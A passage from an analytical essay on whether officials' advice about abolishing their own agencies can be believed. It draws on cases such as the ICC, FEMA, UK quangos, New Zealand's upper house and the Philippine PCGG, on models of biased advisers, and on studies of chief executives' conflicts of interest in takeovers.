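Hogue reports that at least some carriers and shippers thought the ICC's regulations were good for business, and that the industries also feared losing its expertise and its independence from politicians. So Adam Thierer of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, was probably wrong when he wrote in *How to Keep the Promise To Reinvent Government* that if the ICC remained, "only bureaucrats will benefit".

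In June 1994 the House of Representatives voted to remove the entire budget of the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), although Congress eventually cut it by one-third. Congress required two studies only afterwards. It told the ICC to recommend which of its functions to continue, change or eliminate, and it told the Department of Transportation to consider whether the ICC should continue to exist and where its work could go. The ICC had 60 days to complete its study. It began preparing before the law had passed, as its notice shows (Interstate Commerce Commission, 1994), and finished that October.

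Hogue could not find a copy of the study by the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), but other agencies described it. According to the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, the ICC listed 18 regulatory activities for road transport and 27 for railways, and thought that many of them should continue. The Department of Transportation's *Study on Interstate Commerce Commission Functions* (1994) records that the department asked for public comments on the ICC's study. The department then recommended that the government keep fewer functions. This second opinion was not disinterested, because the department also recommended abolishing the ICC and moving the remaining work to itself and other existing agencies (Department of Transportation, 1995).

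GAO had no such stake in the ICC's work, and its conclusions did not fully support either side. *Interstate Commerce Commission* (1994) judged some railway functions essential as long as some customers had no alternative to a dominant railway. GAO doubted that moving those functions would bring much benefit and warned that it could make decisions less independent. It saw more potential for savings in road transport. Barry Hill of GAO later testified, in *Impacts of Eliminating or Transferring Motor Carrier and Other Functions*, that Congress had eliminated trucking activities that GAO had identified as unnecessary.

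GAO's *Interstate Commerce Commission* (1995) estimated that eliminating the ICC and repealing the law it enforced would save $39 million, while the options for transferring its functions would save between $16 million and $28 million. GAO thought that how the government would handle the remaining regulation was potentially more important than the savings. This directed Congress to the useful questions of how much regulation it still wanted and how independent the regulator should be.

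Congress abolished the ICC at the end of 1995 but rejected part of the department's advice. It gave most of the remaining railway work to a new three-member Surface Transportation Board, which was part of the department but made its decisions independently. Smaller shippers and carriers had generally favoured such a body. The ICC's members served out their terms on the new board. In 2015 Congress removed the board from the department.

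Congress abolished the ICC even though the agency had recommended that many of its activities continue, but its supporters preserved a good deal of its work. They were less successful in saving jobs. Congress gave the ICC less than half of its previous budget for its last year, and set aside more than a third of the reduced amount for severance and closing costs.

### When agencies admit their failings

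*Agency Failure and Individual Accountability* (Libgober, 2020) compares two American agencies that Congress ended after severe criticism in the 1970s. Insiders at both spoke openly about the agencies' problems.

The Renegotiation Board recovered excess profits from defence contractors, and Congress had to renew its authority at regular intervals. One of its members, Goodwin Chase, a former banker, began publishing dissents from its decisions. He complained that the Board mainly pursued small contractors and cleared large ones after only limited analysis. At the resulting hearings, Congress learned that another member had been aboard his own yacht when he negotiated a large reduction in a contractor's bill, and that the Board had yet to examine $152 billion of contractors' sales.

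President Carter dismissed three members and made Chase chairman. The Board then recovered more money, but its legal authority had lapsed in 1976, and reformers could not get it renewed. Congress stopped funding the Board in March 1979. A proposal to extend its funding until June lost by about two to one.

Libgober suggests that the Board was shut down because it was becoming effective. Defence contractors had tolerated it while it was weak, but had good reason to fight it as it grew stronger. If this is right, Chase's candour helped provoke the opposition that ended his agency. But Libgober is inferring the motive. The Board's opponents in Congress argued that it had become obsolete, since tens of thousands of other officials already worked on defence contracts, and that its reviews discouraged firms from finding cheaper ways to work.

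The Commodity Exchange Authority, a small part of the Department of Agriculture, regulated trading in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell goods at a later date. Its performance was at least as bad. Once, a trader ignored officials who stood beside him and told him to stop an apparent violation. The head of the Authority told Congress that low job grades were driving away its best accountants and economists. The Authority maintained that the law did not let it seek court injunctions.

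Congress replaced the Commodity Exchange Authority in 1974 with the more powerful Commodity Futures Trading Commission, and ordered that all its staff be transferred. By 1991 the Authority's former staff were earning on average over $12,000 a year more than similar federal employees, in 2019 dollars, although many of the original group had left government by then. The futures markets were growing quickly, and both their users and the largest exchanges wanted a stronger regulator, so admitting weakness was an argument for more money and power. A decision-maker who assumes that admitting failure always hurts an agency will sometimes be mistaken.

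Libgober also used federal payroll records to follow employees through 36 abolitions of heavily criticized agencies. He matched each employee with a similar person at another agency and compared them five years later. In 21 cases, the two groups did not differ significantly in their chance of still working for the federal government. In ten cases the abolished agency's staff were less likely to still work for it, and in five they were more likely. Significant effects on salary were rare and were positive about as often as negative.

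This is better evidence about the personal stake than a count of abolished agencies, but it may miss some of the most relevant people. Libgober could not match everyone, and thinks the losses may fall on people with highly specialised skills, who may also be more senior. Those are the people a minister would ask for a report. Staff who expect to lose their jobs have the same reason to slant their advice whether or not they actually lose them.

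### FEMA and its parent department

President Trump suggested "getting rid of" the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in January 2025, and appointed a council to propose changes. The Independent's *Trump proposed getting rid of FEMA* reports that Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem, whose department contains FEMA, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth led the 12-person council, with former Mississippi governor Phil Bryant as vice-chair. Most members were elected officials, emergency managers and other leaders from Republican states.

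Kristi Noem, the head of FEMA's parent department, was helping to decide whether the department would keep FEMA, although FEMA was not formally assessing itself. CNN's *Trump's FEMA council to recommend dramatic downsizing and overhaul* (2025) reports, from a draft and people familiar with the discussions, that some council members wanted FEMA to be more independent and that public comments overwhelmingly agreed. Noem opposed this and won. The draft would have halved FEMA's workforce and changed its name, but left it and its $25 billion budget in her department. She may have had good reasons to keep disaster response there, but she was a poor choice to judge the question because losing FEMA would have made her department smaller.

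The council approved its final report on 7 May 2026, nearly six months late. It declared that it was "time to close the chapter on FEMA", but according to CBS News' *Trump-appointed FEMA Review Council proposes major redesign of federal disaster response role*, it proposed a leaner agency with a new identity rather than dismantling FEMA. WSKG's *A Trump council recommends overhauling FEMA. Here are 3 key changes* (2026) reports that the council wanted to raise the damage threshold for federal aid by more than 50%, and estimated that 29% of disasters declared between 2012 and 2025 would have fallen short of its new measure. Many of the changes would need new legislation.

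Hersher (2026) reported in September, in *Inside the failed mission to eliminate FEMA*, that David Richardson, who led FEMA for part of 2025 and tried to shrink it, believes the administration has abandoned the goal of eliminating the agency. In *Last Chance*, an opinion article published that autumn, Richardson (2026) discussed a leaked FEMA memorandum containing a plan to wind down routine disaster aid within six months. He did not expect the plan to succeed.

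Richardson writes that his team twice concluded that FEMA needed no more than 1,000 people at its headquarters, where about 6,000 worked. By his account, the department rejected his plan in May 2025 because it would have pre-empted the council. If so, the review delayed the cuts it was supposed to advise on. He also complains that whenever managers remove staff, employees tell the press that FEMA is unprepared for a disaster. Such warnings resemble the British technical experts' strategy, and they could be both self-interested and correct. Richardson has an interest too, because he has staked his reputation on shrinking the agency.

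### British departments as assessors

In 2025 the British government began another review of quangos, the public bodies that work at arm's length from ministers. Business News Wales' *Hundreds of Quangos to be Examined for Potential Closure* reports that each department had to justify the separate existence of every body it was responsible for. Without a compelling case, the government would close the body, merge it or bring its work into the department. Bodies that needed independence from ministers, such as those that scrutinise government, were exempt.

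This places the burden of proof on the body, which is close to the scepticism that the disclosure models recommend. But it also has a department assess a body whose staff and powers it may gain if the body closes. The government also said it would hold the department's minister and top official directly accountable for any body that survived. Both give the department a reason to recommend closure. Some ministers may prefer to keep a separate body that can take the blame for unpopular decisions, so the bias may not always be toward closure.

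The largest closure shows that reorganising an agency can change little. In March 2025, ministers announced that they would abolish NHS England, which ran much of the health service, and move its work into the health department. According to London Loves Business' *'Active government' or more Whitehall chaos?*, the plan to make its staff civil servants failed because its managers earned more than their counterparts in the department. Ministers instead created a new public body so that staff could keep their contracts. The health secretary called the arrangement temporary.

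Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found a similar pattern over a longer period. Its *Consider merging small govt bodies to achieve better value for taxpayer money* notes that governments have tried to reduce the number of public bodies since 2009 while continuing to create new ones. The committee could not tell how carefully governments had considered whether a new body was the best way to do the work.

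In the autumn of 2026, Andy Burnham's government again asked departments to identify bodies whose work they could abolish, streamline or hand to regional mayors. On 23 November Louise Haigh, a senior minister, said the government was considering all arm's-length bodies, as London Loves Business' *Natural England faces abolition as ministers prepare sweeping assault on quangos* reports. She said their number would fall but would not say which ones would go.

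She also declined to rule out abolishing Natural England, the environmental regulator, and its supporters responded as the Youth Justice Board's supporters had. FarmingUK's *Natural England faces axe as ministers consider major shake-up* quotes the head of The Wildlife Trusts, a conservation charity, objecting that this would be the seventh such review in 16 years. Campaigners for more housebuilding cautiously welcomed the idea, but warned that abolishing the regulator would achieve little if ministers kept the underlying rules.

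## When an agency recommends its own abolition, should it be believed?

Most agencies that face abolition argue for keeping at least part of their work, as the Interstate Commerce Commission did. The minister who writes to the taxi agency therefore expects to be told to keep it. If its officials tell her to close the agency and hire the contractor, she will probably take them seriously, because they seem to be giving up their own jobs. This is a *recommendation against interest*, advice that would harm the adviser if followed.

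Dishonest officials would always recommend keeping their agency, and honest ones would recommend replacing it only when that was right. A letter in favour of replacement therefore makes the minister certain that replacement is right. If she had thought it 30% likely that keeping the agency was better, a letter in favour of keeping it could persuade her to do so only if q, the chance that the officials were honest, was at least 4/7.

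That certainty is of little use to this minister, who was going to replace the agency anyway. It would help a minister who was inclined to keep the agency. If she thought keeping it was 70% likely to be right, she would keep it without advice and be right 70% of the time. With q at one half, the officials would recommend replacement in 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% of cases, and she would be right 85% of the time if she followed their advice.

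### Why a biased adviser can be useful

In 1985, the political scientist Randall Calvert showed that a rational decision-maker who receives imperfect advice should sometimes prefer sources that share her leanings, even though this usually looks like poor reasoning.

To see why, imagine two advisers who read the same evidence about the taxi agency but demand different amounts of proof. A neutral adviser recommends replacement in 65% of the cases where it is right and 35% of those where it is wrong. A friend of the agency needs much more convincing. He recommends replacement in only 30% of the cases where it is right, and 5% of those where it is wrong. For the minister who starts out 70% in favour of keeping the agency, a recommendation to replace it has these effects:

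- From the neutral adviser, it raises the probability that replacement is right from 30% to 0.195 / 0.44, or about 44%.
- From the friend, it raises that probability to 0.09 / 0.125, or 72%.

The minister who leans towards keeping the agency would keep it whatever the neutral adviser said, so his advice doesn't help her. The agency's friend can change her mind, and following his advice makes her right 75.5% of the time instead of 70%, even though he misses most cases in which she should replace the agency. The original minister, who leans towards replacement, gains nothing from either adviser. She should ask someone who favours the contractor, and pay attention if even he tells her to keep the agency.

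*When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies Calvert's argument to foreign policy. An unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can warn a leader that a proposal would do harm, and Myers argues that a neutral adviser cannot give the same warning.

An adviser's bias makes the advice more useful only up to a point. In *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, Letterie and Swank (1997) build on Calvert's model and find that a decision-maker ignores an adviser who objects to almost every change. She learns most from an adviser who shares her leanings, but she may also need to persuade a parliament that likes the agency more than she does.

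Suppose the unknown benefit of replacing an agency is equally likely to be any value from −10 to 10. Each person adds a leaning to that benefit and favours replacement if the total is positive. The minister's leaning is +2 and the deciding member of parliament's is −6, so parliament agrees only if it expects a benefit above 6. An adviser who shares the minister's leaning recommends replacement whenever the benefit is above −2. The average benefit in those cases is 4, so parliament refuses. An adviser with a leaning of −4 recommends replacement only when the benefit is above 4. The average is then 7, and parliament agrees. But this adviser recommends replacement 30% of the time, compared with 60% for the first, so the minister loses some reforms she would have liked.

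Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025) argue in *The Choice of Political Advisors* that a leader may do better to stop consulting a loyal adviser if that keeps a more biased but better-informed one truthful.

### Nixon in China

Cukierman and Tommasi (1998), in *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?*, ask why politicians sometimes carry out policies that their opponents have long wanted. President Nixon had a strong anti-communist record when he opened relations with China. Menachem Begin, a hawkish Israeli prime minister, gave up all of Sinai in return for peace with Egypt. Voters know less than the government about whether such a policy is wise, so when a dove proposes concessions, they suspect that he would have proposed them whatever the circumstances.

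A 1995 version of the article works through the example of a referendum. A left-wing leader learns whether the country needs a left-wing policy, a right-wing policy or no change, and then makes a proposal. Under the model's conditions, she proposes the left-wing policy when either that policy or no change is needed, but proposes the right-wing policy only when it is needed. If each policy is needed 20% of the time, voters who see a left-wing proposal put the chance that it is needed at 0.2 / 0.8 = 25%, and they reject it. They accept a right-wing proposal because they are sure it is needed. The leader therefore cannot pass a left-wing policy even when it is needed, much as the taxi agency cannot save itself with a truthful letter.

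Cukierman and Tommasi stress that a leader who proposes a policy is committed to it, but an agency's letter recommending its own abolition commits nobody. Officials who expect the legislature to keep their agency can therefore recommend abolishing it, gain a reputation for candour and keep their salaries.

The argument also requires the audience to know which way the speaker leans. *Why Only Nixon Could Go to China* (Cowen and Sutter 1998) makes the related argument that when voters cannot tell whether an issue depends on facts or values, only a right-wing president can credibly signal that a left-wing policy is desirable. Voters could look up Nixon's record on communism, but the minister may have no comparable way to find out what her officials want.

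### When the successor suits the staff

Suppose the contractor has promised to hire all the agency's staff at higher pay. Self-interested officials now always recommend replacement, while honest ones still report the truth. The original minister starts out thinking it 70% likely that replacement is better. With q at one half, a letter recommending replacement changes that to:

0.7 × 1 / (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.7 / 0.85, or about 82%.

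When the staff stood to lose their jobs, the same letter made her certain. Now a letter in favour of keeping the agency is conclusive, because only honest officials would send it. That letter is also more useful to her, since it can change her decision. If she followed the officials' advice, she would be right 85% of the time.

She may not know about the promise. If she puts the chance of such a promise at one in five, a letter recommending replacement takes her to about 93%. This hardly matters for a minister who already wanted to replace the agency, but it matters a good deal for one who thought replacement only 30% likely to be right:

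| What she believes about the promise | Probability that replacement is right, after the letter |
|---|---|
| There is none | 100% |
| There is a one in five chance of one | 72% |
| There definitely is one | 46% |

In the last case, the decision-maker should keep the agency despite its advice. Before she credits the officials with candour, she should find out who would gain from the successor, and especially whether the officials who wrote the letter would. A change that costs most of the staff their jobs may still benefit the people at the top.

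### Bureau-shaping

The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy developed a theory of why senior officials might want to break up their own organisation. He argued that they care more about the status and quality of their work than about the larger budgets that Niskanen's bureaucrats want, and that they prefer advising ministers in a small unit to managing thousands of people who process forms. He called pursuing this goal *bureau-shaping*. Marsh, Smith and Richards (2000) explain in *Bureaucrats, Politicians and Reform in Whitehall* that officials can do this by reorganising their bureau or by handing its routine and troublesome work to someone else. They can therefore accept a large budget cut without losing anything they value. The taxi agency's director might gladly give licensing to a contractor if she could stay on as head of a six-person policy unit.

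The main test of the theory is Next Steps, a British reform of 1988. The prime minister's Efficiency Unit proposed moving the government's executive work, such as paying benefits, out of the main departments and into partly separate agencies. Each would have its own budget, chief executive and performance targets. *The Executive Agency Revolution in Whitehall* (James, 2003) compares two explanations of the reform, one based on the public interest and the other on bureau-shaping.

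James expected about 95% of civil servants to end up in the new agencies if the reform had served the public interest, and between half and three-quarters if it had served senior officials. His final chapter, *The Perspectives, Findings about Practice and the Future Use of Executive Agencies*, gives the figure for 2001 as 57%. On average, 70% of each department's senior officials stayed in the parent department, close to ministers.

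Marsh and colleagues disagree with Dunleavy. They draw on interviews with 77 senior civil servants, 51 of them retired, and conclude that politicians played the larger part in creating the agencies. Some officials said they enjoyed management. The most senior officials had always done a great deal of it, while people several grades below them did most of the detailed policy work. Marsh and colleagues also found that the reform left senior officials with more management to do, which is the opposite of what bureau-shapers would want.

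Interviews can't easily settle this, because officials are unlikely to say they reorganised government for their own convenience. James compared what people said with what they chose. In his account, politicians started the process by pressing departments to pay more attention to management. Senior officials could have become hands-on managers, but they adopted a reform that gave that work to others. He doesn't think they were purely selfish, since they also believed this was the best way to make policy. He adds that officials in the Efficiency Unit had an interest in producing a reform the government could carry out, and that staff in some specialist bodies wanted more independence.

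The numbers fit bureau-shaping, but they could also reflect the different kinds of work involved. Advising ministers probably takes a higher proportion of senior people than paying benefits does, so most senior officials might have stayed in the departments whatever they wanted. James has a stronger case that the reform suited senior officials than that they supported it for that reason. The first point is enough for a minister who receives such a proposal. If splitting up a department doesn't hurt the people who recommend it, their recommendation deserves no extra credit for being against their interest.

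Some of the new agencies were later privatised. James counts 16 privatisations, and a senior Cabinet Office official told him that nearly all of them involved considerable input from the agency's own staff. Two were management buy-outs. A manager who recommends a buy-out is proposing to end a public body and own its successor, so the minister has good reason to get a second opinion on the price.

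### New Zealand's Legislative Council

On 15 August 1950, the upper house of New Zealand's parliament voted 27 to 20 for a bill to abolish itself, according to *Upper House*, a newspaper report in Papers Past. Its members seemed to be putting the country ahead of their own seats.

The prime minister, Sidney Holland, had arranged the result. His National Party had promised abolition in the 1949 election. He then appointed 29 new members, all of whom had promised to support the bill, according to NZHistory, a government history website. The opposition nicknamed them the "suicide squad". Te Ara (2009), the national encyclopedia, gives the number of appointees as 26, and another NZHistory page, *Sound*, gives 25.

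The recommendation therefore came from a political party that wanted the Council gone. The new members had accepted their seats in order to abolish them, and had held them for only a few months. Longer-serving members had more to lose, because their seven-year terms were renewable and governments used the seats mainly to reward loyal service. The newspaper reported that every new member voted for the bill and that two of the bill's supporters were absent. Even on the lowest count of new members, at most four of the 27 votes for the bill could have come from longer-serving members.

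The Legislative Council's vote for its own abolition does not show whether it did useful work. New Zealanders had better reasons to abolish it, including the widespread view that it served no useful purpose. A parliamentary committee had earlier heard a great deal of evidence on the question but could not agree on a recommendation. Te Ara suggests that Labour would have found it hard to ask a Council with a Labour majority to "sign its own death warrant". Holland avoided that problem by appointing members who would vote for abolition. The *Legislative Council Abolition Act 1950* came into force on 1 January 1951.

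### The Civil Aeronautics Board

The US Civil Aeronautics Board controlled airline fares and decided which airlines could fly which routes. In July 1975 it published a study by a special team of its staff, *Regulatory reform, report of C.A.B. special staff* (1975), which recommended that Congress phase out most of the Board's control over fares and market entry. A law journal printed the main recommendations as *Report of the CAB Special Staff on Regulatory Reform* (1975).

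Of the three cases, this one gives the most reason to believe an agency. The people who wrote the proposal worked for the Board, and it would have removed most of the Board's reason to exist. Unlike Holland's appointees, they had not taken their posts on condition that they reach this conclusion.

Still, the team proposed to end the Board's main powers gradually, so team members could expect several more years of work. Others wanted change too, and a White House memorandum that October, *Airline Reform Legislation* (1975), described a bill to remove restrictions on airlines' routes within five years. Staff who saw reform coming might have hoped to help run it. Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in 1978, and the Board did not close until 1985, ten years after the report.

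Alfred Kahn, who chaired the Board from 1977 to 1978, is much better known for dismantling it, but his support for abolition is weaker evidence. He was a Cornell University economist who already favoured more competition when President Carter, a supporter of deregulation, appointed him. He could return to his university, and successful deregulation would improve his reputation. Congress had good reason to listen to his arguments because he understood the industry's economics well, but it had no reason to treat them as an admission by the Board.

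Congress also had evidence from people whose jobs did not depend on the answer. At the request of a Senate subcommittee chairman, GAO updated and extended Theodore Keeler's study of airline regulation. The resulting report, *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible in the United States*, supported the case for change, and Congress could use it without having to judge the motives of the Board's staff.

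### The Philippine Commission on Good Government

The Philippines created the Presidential Commission on Good Government in 1986 to recover wealth that President Ferdinand Marcos and his associates had acquired illegally. Its chairman, Andres Bautista, later wrote to President Benigno Aquino III that the commission was finishing a draft law to abolish itself in two years. Ronda reported in *PCGG abolished in 2 years* that the commission would first hand its court cases to the Department of Justice and its recovered assets to the Department of Finance.

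Bautista stood to lose his post, but he had not held it for long. *Chiz welcomes PCGG abolition but not after*, a Philippine Senate press release from January 2011, described him and his colleagues as the commission's new officials. He had come from a well-paid corporate job. Longer-serving staff had more at stake, and an earlier abolition bill, Pimentel's *An Act Abolishing the Presidential Commission on Good Government (PCGG)*, would have paid them two months' salary for every year of service.

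It is harder to say whether Aquino appointed Bautista with abolition in mind. President Estrada had already called for abolition in 1998, as the Inquirer recalled in its editorial *Who's afraid of the PCGG?* (2022). Bautista could have guessed that Aquino might welcome it, but such a guess falls well short of the promises Holland's appointees made.

*The honest PCGG head*, a 2013 Inquirer column, argued that the proposal proved the chairman's honesty, because a corrupt chairman would want the commission to survive so that he could go on making money from it. But a corrupt official might also want to close an agency before anyone examined its books. Senator Chiz Escudero supported abolition but wanted an audit of the seized assets first. An audit would protect the public whatever the chairman's motives, and an honest chairman would have no reason to object.

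The commission still existed many years after the proposal. In 2017 the speaker of the House of Representatives suggested moving its work to the Office of the Solicitor General, which represents the government in court. *PCGG chief* (2017) reports that the commission's acting chairman, Reynold Munsayac, praised the speaker and the solicitor general and left the decision to the president. His answer gave the president almost no information about whether the commission was still useful.

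Senator Richard Gordon, whose committee held hearings on the plan, doubted that the proposed successor, the solicitor general's office, could give the work enough attention. Its lawyers were already handling an average of 1,400 cases, according to the Senate of the Philippines' *Gordon not likely to endorse abolition of PCGG* (2018). In September 2022, with Marcos's son now president, another legislator filed a bill to abolish the commission. The Inquirer's *Abolish PCGG, it 'outlived its usefulness'* (2022) reports that the commission had recovered about $5 billion by then. The Marcos family had an obvious interest in who would take over the remaining cases and how hard the successor would pursue them.

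## How is the bias detected, and how large is it?

Suppose the taxi agency reports that switching to the contractor would save £1 million a year. The minister suspects that the true figure is higher, and that the officials lowered it to protect their jobs. She can investigate in four ways:

- She can ask an outsider the same question and compare the two answers.
- She can compare assessors who have a lot to lose with assessors who have little to lose, provided the difference in stakes has nothing to do with the merits of the case.
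- She can check the agency's underlying records again.
- She can give identical facts to people in different roles and see whether the role changes their answers.

### What each method can show

An outside assessment is usually the easiest comparison to get. Suppose the agency puts the saving at £1 million and a consultancy puts it at £5 million. Some or all of the £4 million difference may be the consultancy's error. If the true saving is £2 million, the agency has understated it by £1 million and the consultancy has overstated it by £3 million. The consultancy may hope for a contract to manage the switch, or it may have made an honest mistake, such as leaving out the cost of appeals against refused licences, which the agency's staff deal with every week. An outside body may also stand to gain the agency's work, as the US Department of Transportation did when it assessed the Interstate Commerce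 Commission.

Agreement between the two would not settle the matter either, because the consultancy may have taken its costs from the agency's accounts.

Comparing assessors with different stakes requires many assessors. Suppose a government asks 200 directors whether it should close their agencies. Of the 100 who will retire next year anyway, 40 recommend closure, compared with 20 of the other 100. The directors with longer careers ahead seem to be protecting their jobs, but the difference could also arise because they run newer agencies that deserve to survive. The comparison is convincing only if the directors' stakes differ for a reason unrelated to their agencies, such as their dates of birth. Even then, it measures only the average bias of a group, so the government cannot use it to tell whether a particular director slanted a report.

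Checking the records tests the agency's facts directly, as researchers in India did when they re-measured pollution that auditors had already reported. Suppose an auditor finds 20 mistakes in the taxi agency's recorded waiting times, and 18 of them make the agency look faster than it was. If honest mistakes were equally likely to go either way, 18 or more out of 20 would favour the agency only about once in 5,000 times. Someone may have altered the files, but a badly designed form could have the same effect if it counted waiting time from when an application was complete instead of when it arrived. The auditor also can't correct figures that depend on judgement, such as how much of the head office's rent belongs to licensing.

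Assigning roles at random gives the clearest evidence that a role changes people's advice. Suppose the minister gives the same file to a large group of officials from elsewhere. She tells a randomly chosen half to imagine that they run the agency and the rest to imagine that they run the contractor. If 70% of the first half and 40% of the second recommend keeping the agency, the 30-percentage-point difference is due to the role, apart from chance. She still does not know which half is closer to the truth. She could add a third group with no role to measure the effect of each role separately. If 60% of that group recommended keeping the agency, the agency's role would have added 10 points and the contractor's role would have removed 20.

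An experiment like this probably understates the bias, because volunteers who imagine running an agency have much less to lose than people who have spent twenty years building one. The minister cannot make the real officials swap places with the contractor, but a researcher can easily put the same AI system in both roles.

### Managers' wealth and takeover bids

The best statistical evidence on replacement itself comes from company takeovers. The target company's chief executive helps decide whether to seek a buyer and leads the response to any bid. Chief executives usually lose their jobs during a takeover or soon afterwards, and few find another post in a public company.

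Researchers in this field mostly observe what managers do, such as resisting a bid, and have less evidence of what managers tell their boards. Their results therefore show how much a manager's stake affects decisions, which could happen, for example, through slanted advice or through a refusal to meet a bidder.

Walkling and Long (1984), in *Agency Theory, Managerial Welfare, and Takeover Bid Resistance*, studied cash tender offers, in which a bidder offers to buy shares directly from a company's shareholders at a stated price. They found that managers who stood to gain more personal wealth from a takeover were less likely to resist it.

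This fits the idea that managers look after themselves, but their gains depend largely on how many shares they own, which varies a lot between kinds of company. Morck, Shleifer and Vishny (1987), in *Characteristics of Hostile and Friendly Takeover Targets*, examined this problem using 454 of the largest American companies in 1980. Over the next five years, outside buyers or the companies' own managers bought 82 of them. Morck and colleagues called a takeover hostile if the bidder had not negotiated with the board beforehand and the board did not accept the first offer as it stood. By this definition, 40 of the takeovers were hostile and 42 were friendly.

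| | All companies | Friendly targets | Hostile targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the company owned by its board | 10.9% | 20.8% | 8.3% |
| Median value of the top two officers' shares | $2.3 million | $6.0 million | $0.8 million |
| Founder or founder's family in top management | 24% | 40% | 10% |

Executives with the most to gain from a high price did tend to lead the targets of friendly takeovers. But Morck and colleagues offer another explanation. An executive who owns a large part of a company can block almost any bid, so hostile bids for such companies might fail or never happen, and would then be missing from a list of completed takeovers.

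The hostile targets were also typically older and slower-growing, with a low market value relative to their physical assets. Their bidders may have wanted to close or sell parts of the business, and the managers may have objected to those plans regardless of the effect on their own wealth. Morck and colleagues also suspected a problem in Walkling and Long's sample, because its bidders already owned implausibly large stakes in their targets, 11% in contested offers and 27% in uncontested ones.

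A manager who resists a takeover bid may be trying to get a better price for the shareholders. Kyriazis (2003) studied how British companies defended themselves after receiving a bid. Most of the defences made the bid significantly less likely to succeed, which suited the managers, but most also increased shareholders' gains, by between 9% and 14%. A board therefore can't infer much from a chief executive's advice to reject a bid alone, because the chief executive would give the same advice to keep a job or to raise the price.

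### Chief executives near retirement

Researchers can compare chief executives of different ages, because their stakes in a takeover differ for reasons that have less to do with the type of company. Reaching retirement age changes what a chief executive would lose in a takeover, but not what the company is worth to a buyer. If she plans to retire at 65, she gives up ten years in the job if a buyer takes over when she is 55, but almost nothing if it happens when she is 65.

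Jenter and Lewellen (2015), in *CEO Preferences and Acquisitions*, used this difference to study American public companies from 1989 to 2007. They allowed for other characteristics of the companies and their chief executives, and for a wave of mergers in the late 1990s. A company's chance of receiving a successful takeover bid each year was about 4.4% if its chief executive was just below retirement age, and 5.8% if the chief executive was 64 to 66. Most of the increase came abruptly at retirement age, which is hard to explain by a gradual change in the companies or their leaders' energy.

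If chief executives of retirement age judge bids as their shareholders would want, the difference of 1.4 percentage points measures the sales that younger ones prevent, which is about a quarter of all the sales that ought to happen (1.4 / 5.8 = 24%). Jenter and Lewellen report that buyers of American companies between 1990 and 2012 paid a median premium of 36% over the share price before the announcement. If the missing sales would have earned the same premium, shareholders lose about 0.014 × 0.36, or 0.5% of the company's value, for every year that a younger chief executive is in charge. This estimate is rough, but it is probably the closest available to a monetary measure of the bias in a replacement decision.

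The calculation fails if chief executives near retirement are too eager to sell, perhaps because they want a last large payment or want to avoid the trouble of finding a successor. Such executives would probably accept worse offers, but Jenter and Lewellen found that their shareholders received slightly higher premiums than the shareholders of younger chief executives, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The pattern also did not seem stronger where a company was likely to have trouble finding a successor. They found no evidence that older chief executives were selling to cash in their own shares, or that buyers were more often targeting them for poor performance.

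Jenter and Lewellen combined into an index six measures of how well a board was likely to control its chief executive, including how many shares the directors owned, how independent the board was and whether the chief executive also chaired it. When this index was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between companies, the effect of retirement age fell from 2.4 to 0.7 percentage points. Buyers also acquired companies with young chief executives more often when the boards were stronger. Well-governed companies may differ in other ways, but both results are what one would expect if only weak boards let young chief executives turn down good offers.

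A stake can also affect a decision before anyone writes a report. The increase at retirement age was similar when Jenter and Lewellen counted all bids, not only successful ones. Buyers may approach older chief executives because they expect them to be more receptive. If so, some companies with younger chief executives never receive an offer for their boards to consider. Similarly, the taxi minister might never hear from a good contractor who expected the agency to obstruct the handover.

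### Executives who gain from the sale

A chief executive who will receive a bonus or a new job from the buyer has a reason to favour the sale, and perhaps to accept too low a price. The taxi agency's officials were in a similar position when the contractor promised to hire them at higher pay.

*What's In It For Me?* (Hartzell, Ofek and Yermack, 2002) studied 311 large American companies whose acquisitions were announced between 1995 and 1997. About half of their chief executives initially became officers of the merged company, and 57% joined the buyer's board. About 27% received a special cash payment, which averaged $4.4 million. In 12% of cases, the target's board also created or enlarged a golden parachute when it approved the merger.

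Executives seem to trade some of these benefits for others. Those who became officers of the merged company received about $4.7 million less in cash negotiated as part of the deal. Hartzell and colleagues say that some buyers were in effect paying chief executives to give up control, or equivalently that some chief executives were giving up cash for their new jobs.

They then tested whether shareholders also paid by comparing the number of special benefits each chief executive received with the rise in the target's share price over the 20 days up to and including the announcement. The median rise was 21%. Each additional benefit was associated with a rise about 2.5 percentage points smaller, although chance alone would produce a result this strong about 8% of the time if there were no real relationship. No single benefit had a statistically significant effect. Among chief executives with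 below-median holdings in their companies, each additional benefit was associated with a rise 3.9 points smaller, and chance was less likely to produce such a result. We would expect this pattern if there were a conflict of interest, because these executives lost less of their own money if the price was low.

The average target in the sample was worth about $1.27 billion before the offer, so 2.5% of its value was about $32 million, roughly seven times the average special payment. If the estimate is right, a special payment to the chief executive can save the buyer several times its cost. Hartzell and colleagues describe the likely result as a transfer of wealth from the target's shareholders to the buyer's.

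The study does not conclude that shareholders would be better off without such payments to chief executives, because it only had data on completed deals. Some of those deals might have collapsed if the chief executive had received nothing, and shareholders would then have missed the whole premium instead of losing a few points of it. The sample also omits every sale that a chief executive blocked because the personal terms were too poor.

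*Are Acquisition Premiums Lower because of Target CEOs' Conflicts of Interest?* (Bargeron, Schlingemann and colleagues, 2010) casts doubt on the idea that executives sell their companies cheaply to keep their jobs. It covers 1,138 cash acquisitions between 1994 and 2006. The buyer kept the target's chief executive in 375 of them, and shareholders in those deals did not receive a lower premium. Buyers were more likely to keep chief executives of specialised companies that were performing well, which suggests that they wanted the executives' knowledge.

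A buyer who values a chief executive may also pay more for the company, which could hide a discount that the chief executive had conceded. Bargeron and colleagues tried several statistical methods meant for such problems and still found no discount. Their results conflict less than they seem to with those of Hartzell and colleagues, who found a clear pattern only when they added jobs, board seats and cash payments together. Hartzell and colleagues' estimates for jobs alone were too uncertain to show an effect.

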